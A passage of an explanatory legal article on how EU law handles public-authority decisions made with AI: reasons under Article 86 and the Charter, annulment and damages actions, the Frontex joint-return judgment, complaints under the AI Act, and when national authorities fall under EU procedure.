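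| The law should set a benchmark for the depth of reasons | Partly met by "main elements" in Article 86 and by the GDPR ruling |
| The law should say what the duty requires of a system's design | Mostly open; Article 13 still serves the deployer's understanding |
| Authorities should say how they considered other information | Not met, unless courts read it into "main elements" |

The most concrete guidance on how detailed an explanation must be came from a lawsuit over a phone contract, although Fink had wanted the legislature to spare people from having to sue. That case concerned the GDPR, and no court has yet given comparable guidance on what *Elf Aquitaine* requires of an authority that relied on AI.

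### Whether the existing standards suffice

Some administrative lawyers doubt that AI needs new standards of explanation. When a caseworker refuses a benefit, people expect the authority to connect the facts of their case to the legal rule, not to describe what happened in the caseworker's brain. A complete technical account of a model's calculations could fail to make that connection. On this view, the authority owes the same explanation with or without AI, and if it cannot give one, it has not met its duty.

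This is a good argument against treating the source code as the explanation. It also leads to Fink's result in the traveller's case, since a security label does not connect any fact about the traveller to the conditions for entry. It works less well against automation bias. If the legal reasons need not match what caused the decision, an officer can accept the label first and look for supporting facts afterwards. Human officials have always been able to justify prejudiced decisions in this way, but software used at every border post could repeat the same error in thousands of refusals, each with its own plausible justification.

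Galetta and Hofmann also defend the existing principles, but draw stricter requirements from them. They rely on the duty of care, which obliges an authority to base its decisions on complete, accurate and reliable information. They therefore argue that the reasons for a decision should disclose that the authority used an automated system, which databases the system drew on, and how the data it processed relates to the decision. They worry that software that reconstructs a plausible reason from an output may give a reason different from what influenced the result.

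They are less enthusiastic about general descriptions of a system. French law already lets people ask for the criteria and weightings behind public authorities' algorithmic decisions. Galetta and Hofmann find the early experience with this law not particularly promising, since knowing how a system works may not help someone understand their own case. The traveller would probably learn more from the watch-list entry and its source than from a table of weightings.

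Their requirements come close to the benchmarks Fink found missing, but they remain a scholarly proposal until a court or legislature adopts them. Galetta and Hofmann also ask whether the software is part of the file that a person may inspect under Article 41(2)(b). Fink and Gentile raise a similar possibility for training data and source code. The Court of Justice did not have to decide this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because that case concerned the GDPR.

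### How the Charter and digital laws fit together

By 2025, Fink was presenting the explanation rights as complementary. Leiden University's *Melanie Fink Presents on 'Good Administration in the Age of AI'* summarises her talk that June at the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU bodies. Fink argued that Article 41 of the Charter can fill gaps where laws such as the AI Act cover only certain systems. Those laws, in turn, extend similar standards to private companies. The Charter is also harder to change, while ordinary legislation can be more detailed and adapt faster. She was developing the argument in an article with Demková.

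The Digital Omnibus illustrates her point about stability. The legislature postponed the high-risk rules a year after the talk, but the duty to give reasons stayed in force. However, the claim that the two bodies of law together create comprehensive coverage goes too far. Suppose a private landlord uses software to rank prospective tenants, then uses their own judgment to choose between them. Article 41 does not bind the landlord, Annex III does not list private renting, and the GDPR right applies only to automated decisions. A rejected applicant may therefore have no right to an explanation under any of these provisions.

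### Reasons that people supply

The Veni project starts from a broader idea of what reasons are for. Lawyers have come to treat them mainly as a means of contesting decisions, Fink says in Leiden University's announcement, but they can also help a person feel seen or heard as a human being. Leiden University's *Gateways for Humanity*, about a talk she gave in Liège in 2023, explains that reasoning obligations guard against human flaws such as arbitrariness by making officials find objective justifications. Fink thinks they can also let human virtues such as empathy into the procedure. Even accurate "robot explanations" do not solve the problem if people lack the experience of empathy.

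Fink therefore asks how people can supply the reasons a machine cannot give, with civil servants acting as gatekeepers between the machine and the citizen. An officer would explain the refusal to the traveller in terms of their journey and answers. Neither Article 86 nor the *Elf Aquitaine* test expressly requires an explanation from a human, and this arrangement would not by itself create a legal right to one.

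However, an officer can supply reasons for a decision that the machine has in effect already made. Galetta and Hofmann's objection to reconstructed reasons applies to people too, and a kind, well-written letter could make this harder to see. Fink's proposal works only if the officer forms the reasons before deciding and can admit the traveller when they don't support a refusal. Fink and Morozova (2026), in *What It Means to Be Human in the Automated State*, ask whether legal tools designed for encounters between people can be adapted to automation, or whether the law needs new ones.

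## How people can challenge decisions made with AI

The traveller may want to challenge the refusal whether or not the authority gives good reasons. They can go to a national court if a national authority made the decision, but only the EU courts can rule on the conduct of EU bodies. Fink points out that the EU courts have no special procedure for fundamental rights complaints, so the traveller has to use the general ones. National authorities make most decisions about entry, but suppose that an EU agency refused this traveller because of the "security risk" label.

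### Annulling the decision

Under Article 263 TFEU, the traveller normally has two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, to annul the refusal. Fink calls this action notorious for its strict conditions on who may bring it. A person can challenge a decision addressed to them, but for most other acts they must show "direct and individual concern", which is very hard if the act affects many people in the same way.

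The traveller could challenge the refusal in the EU courts because the agency addressed it to them. They would struggle to challenge the agency's earlier decision to adopt the software or its risk criteria, because that decision affects everyone who applies. They probably could not challenge the label separately either, because the EU courts generally treat a preparatory step as part of the final decision.

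The court's review is also limited where an EU body has wide discretion, because the judges then check its assessment only for a manifest error. They would ask whether the agency's view was plainly untenable, not whether they would have admitted the traveller themselves. An agency could argue that following a system with good test results can hardly be a manifest error.

This limit does not protect the agency if it broke the rules of procedure. The court can annul a refusal simply because the agency failed to hear the traveller or to give adequate reasons. Since *Technische Universität München* in 1991, the Court of Justice has held that such guarantees matter even more where an authority has wide discretion. A refusal justified only by an AI system's output may therefore be one of the easier ones to overturn. But the traveller might gain little, since the agency would have to decide again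 and could refuse again with better reasons.

### Claiming damages

To be compensated for a missed conference, the traveller must bring an action for damages under Articles 268 and 340 TFEU, because annulment does not provide compensation. They must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives rights to individuals, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the breach and the damage.

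The usual test for a "sufficiently serious" breach comes from the Court of Justice's *Laboratoires pharmaceutiques Bergaderm and Goupil v Commission* (2000). The authority must have "manifestly and gravely" disregarded the limits on its discretion, so an ordinary mistake is not enough. But if the authority had little or no discretion, breaking the rule may be enough by itself. The traveller would therefore do better to rely on a strict duty, such as the duty to hear them, than to argue that the agency misjudged the risk. They would still have to show that a hearing would probably have changed the result.

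### Whether relying on AI could excuse an authority

Fink's main worry about remedies concerns the seriousness of the breach. Her argument runs as follows:

1. An authority is liable only if its error was flagrant or inexcusable.
2. In deciding this, the Court of Justice has taken into account whether the authority reasonably relied on another authority's assessment.
3. Behind this lies the idea that authorities may trust certain sources without double-checking them.
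4. If an AI system counted as such a source, an authority that followed a wrong recommendation would have an excuse.

Fink and Gentile concluded in 2023 that the prospects of contesting decisions made with AI "could be slim". They did not claim that the Court had taken the last step.

If following the label counts in an authority's favour, officers may also see overriding it as riskier, even when they have good grounds. Liability law would then encourage the automation bias that Article 14 is meant to counter.

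The two judgments that Fink and Gentile cite give this analogy only limited support. In the earlier case, *The Queen v H. M. Treasury, ex parte British Telecommunications plc* (1996), the company sought compensation for its compliance costs after the United Kingdom misread a public procurement directive when writing it into national law. The Court of Justice held that the breach was not sufficiently serious because the directive was unclear, the United Kingdom had interpreted it in good faith, other member states had read it the same way, and no case law offered guidance. The Court added that the European Commission had not raised the matter when the United Kingdom adopted its rules, so any "reliance" here was at most on the Commission's silence.

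The later case, *Robins*, concerned 836 former employees of an insolvent company who stood to lose part of their pensions. One would receive only 20% of what they had expected, and another only 49%. According to the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *The Member States are not required to finance rights to old-age benefits* (2007), the British rules gave too little protection. But a 1995 Commission report had concluded that those rules appeared to meet the directive's requirements. The Court told the national judges to consider this report, the directive's lack of clarity and all other relevant factors.

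Both cases were about a state making general rules under an unclear directive. The traveller's case is about whether one person poses a risk, which the officer can investigate by looking at the passport, asking questions and reading the invitation. The Commission's opinion also has some weight because, unlike a software company, the Commission is officially tasked with monitoring how member states apply EU law.

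An authority arguably has a stronger case for the excuse when it relies on AI than when it relies on the Commission's silence, if it can show that the system passed the AI Act's conformity assessment, that independent tests found few errors, and that its staff followed the instructions. But for most uses in Annex III, including border control, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. And a low error rate across thousands of travellers does not excuse an officer who ignores clear signs of a mistake in one case. If the excuse applies to AI at all, it should depend on what the authority knew about the system and what the officer could have checked.

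No EU court appears to have decided the point, and the most useful recent guidance comes from a case that did not involve AI.

### A family on a Frontex flight

In October 2016, a Syrian couple and their four children arrived on the Greek island of Milos. They told the authorities they wanted to apply for asylum, but eleven days after they arrived, Greece and Frontex flew them to Türkiye in a joint operation. Fearing that Türkiye would send them back to Syria, they fled to Iraq. They later sued Frontex for about €136,000.

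The General Court dismissed the claim in September 2023. It reasoned that only member states decide on asylum and returns, so Frontex could not have caused the damage by supporting the operation. Fink and Rijpma (2023) criticised this outcome in *Responsibility in Joint Returns after WS and Others v Frontex*.

On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice largely set the dismissal aside in *WS and Others v Frontex*. It held that Frontex had to check that a written, enforceable return decision existed for everyone on the flight. Frontex did not have to judge whether those decisions were right. The ruling concerns a 2016 regulation that the EU has since replaced.

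Frontex argued that it could trust documents from national authorities unless it had clear signs that they might be wrong. This closely resembles the excuse that worries Fink. The Court of Justice answered that the duty of EU bodies and member states to cooperate in good faith does not release Frontex from a specific duty to check. The Court left open whether national documents enjoy a presumption of legality, because Greece had sent a list of people who had not applied for asylum, not a list of people with return decisions.

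Two lessons seem to carry over to AI, although the Court did not draw them. If the law requires an authority to verify something, the authority cannot defend itself by saying it trusted another source. An authority must also make sure that the information it relies on answers the legal question. A security label based only on statistical resemblance to earlier cases may be no more informative about the conditions for entry than the Greek list was about return decisions. It is less certain that the AI Act contains a comparable duty to verify, because the oversight duty in Article 26(2) does not expressly require anyone to check every output.

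The judgment also deals with responsibility when several authorities contribute to the same harm. The General Court had treated the flight as Greece's sole responsibility. The Court of Justice held that Greece's liability does not automatically exclude that of Frontex, whose own failures may have contributed. It did not examine whether the family could claim the full amount from either of them, because the family had raised that argument too late. If an agency supplies a risk label and a national office acts on it, both could in principle be liable, but the traveller may need to prove each one's wrongdoing in a different court.

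The family must still prove causation. The Court accepted that their flight to Iraq need not break the causal link if it was a reasonable response to their situation, and it stressed how vulnerable asylum seekers are. A court might be less sympathetic to a business traveller who books an expensive alternative after a refusal.

The case has gone back to the General Court, according to the Court of Justice's press release *Joint return operations* (2025), and no new ruling appears to have followed. Greece had meanwhile agreed to pay the family €75,000 under a settlement before the European Court of Human Rights, but nine years after the flight the family still did not know whether Frontex would have to pay anything.

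Lourenço's *Addressing the Accountability Gap* (2026) places the judgment in a wider debate about whether EU courts have "shielded" Frontex and whether the EU's supposedly complete system of remedies has a gap. Fink's contribution to this debate includes *Redressing Fundamental Rights Violations by the EU* (Cambridge University Press, 2024), which she edited as part of the work on redress that Leiden University lists among her past projects.

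### A complaints body for AI

Because both court actions are difficult, Fink proposed in 2021 that people should also be able to complain to an independent body about AI-supported decisions. Article 47 of the Charter does not prevent the EU from adding this option alongside the courts. The draft AI Act provided for a European board and national supervisory authorities, but gave individuals no way to complain to them.

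Fink pointed to three existing models, which differ considerably in strength. Companies can appeal certain European Chemicals Agency decisions to a board of appeal, which can replace the decision or send it back. People who believe that an EU body has misused their personal data can complain to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which must tell them the outcome, and they can challenge its decision in court. Frontex has a fundamental rights officer who receives complaints about its operations.

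The Syrian family's experience suggests that Frontex is a poor model. They complained in January 2017 and received the officer's final report in October 2020. In between, the Greek police closed their investigation and refused to share the findings. The family objected that the final report did not address Frontex's role. The Court of Justice noted that the officer works independently but within Frontex's organisation, and that the procedure under the 2016 regulation did not guarantee the safeguards of an effective remedy, such as legal representation.

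Under Article 85 of the final AI Act, any person or company with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems and their users comply. The complainant does not have to be personally affected, so a charity could complain about the border software without first finding a traveller who had been refused.

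Article 74(9) gives this supervisory role to the EDPS for EU bodies, except when the Court of Justice acts as a court. For national border and asylum authorities, each member state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence.

Article 85 therefore largely provides the independent body that Fink wanted, but the remedy is weaker than she seems to have had in mind. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. The article does not oblige the authority to rule on the complainant's case, and the authority cannot order the border agency to admit the traveller. A complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, but a refusal can be wrong even if everyone complied with the Act. If the label came from a mistaken date of birth, the traveller would probably do better to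 complain to the EDPS about inaccurate data.

The Digital Omnibus further limits the right to complain under Article 85. It postponed the duties on human oversight, though not Article 85 itself, and until those duties apply, a complaint that an agency neglected them has no legal basis in the Act.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2023, Fink and Gentile saw some hope in a proposal to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Commission's draft of September 2022 would have let national courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output, unless the defendant rebutted this. At Fink's panel in 2022, Tamás Molnár of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had similarly proposed shifting the burden of proof to put victims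 on a more equal footing, according to Leiden Law Blog.

The directive would not have changed the rules for suing EU bodies, but Fink and Gentile hoped it would have an indirect effect. Article 340 TFEU bases the EU's liability on principles common to the member states' laws, so a change in all those laws might eventually influence the EU courts. In any case, a presumption of causality would have helped little against the excuse of reasonable reliance, which concerns how serious the breach was.

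In February 2025, the Commission announced plans to withdraw its AI liability proposal because it expected no agreement. This was shortly after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised EU regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects had looked poor even before then. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to the European Association of Private International Law's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The Commission said it would consider a revised proposal or another approach.

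A new Product Liability Directive did become law. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it mainly compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, and a wrongly refused traveller will usually have suffered none of these.

### When national authorities must follow EU procedure

People are more likely to face an AI-supported decision by a national authority. A border force that applies EU entry rules already acts within the scope of EU law. In her 2025 Verfassungsblog post, Fink asks about fields governed mainly by national law, such as public benefits.

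She argues that the AI Act can bring only parts of those procedures under the Charter. The Court of Justice requires a direct relationship between EU law and what the authority did, so the existence of an EU law on AI is not enough. Usually, a specific EU rule must regulate the authority's activity. The Charter does not cover aspects that EU law does not regulate, but it does cover national rules, such as those on evidence or legal aid, that an authority needs in order to carry out an EU obligation.

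The AI Act has few rules on what authorities may decide with an AI system. Fink therefore expects the Act to make the Charter apply more readily to the procedure for making a decision than to its substance, especially at the stages closest to the use of AI. In her example, an authority uses AI to estimate which students are likely to commit student loan fraud, then decides whose home to inspect and, possibly, who must repay the money.

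| Stage | Relevant rules in the AI Act | What Fink thinks follows |
|---|---|---|
| Risk profile | Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27); human oversight (Article 26(2)) | Clearly within the scope of EU law |
| Home inspection | Right to an explanation (Article 86) | EU standards may govern reasons, hearing and remedies; whether the visit violated privacy probably remains a matter for national law |
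| Repayment order | Right to an explanation (Article 86) | The same for procedure; whether the order was discriminatory probably remains a matter for national law |

Fink is confident only about the risk profile. On the two later decisions, the inspection and the repayment order, she writes that "we may thus speculate". The inspection is particularly uncertain because Article 86 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and an authority would say that a short visit has neither. A repayment order clearly has legal effects, but it is further from the AI system and may rest mainly on what the inspectors found.

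If Fink is right, a student could demand reasons that meet the EU standard and might get a remedy that national law does not offer. National courts could also refer questions about those rights to the Court of Justice, which would give the Court influence over national administrative law. The practical effect depends on how much protection national law already gives.

This argument may not help with the student's most serious complaint, that the system singled out a particular group. Fink acknowledges that other EU rules could bring the complaint under the Charter. The GDPR is an obvious candidate, since the authority must process personal data to create the profile.

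The argument also depends on Articles 26 and 27, which the Digital Omnibus postponed. A student who receives a repayment order in early 2027 would have to rely on national law, the GDPR or a disputed reading of Article 86.
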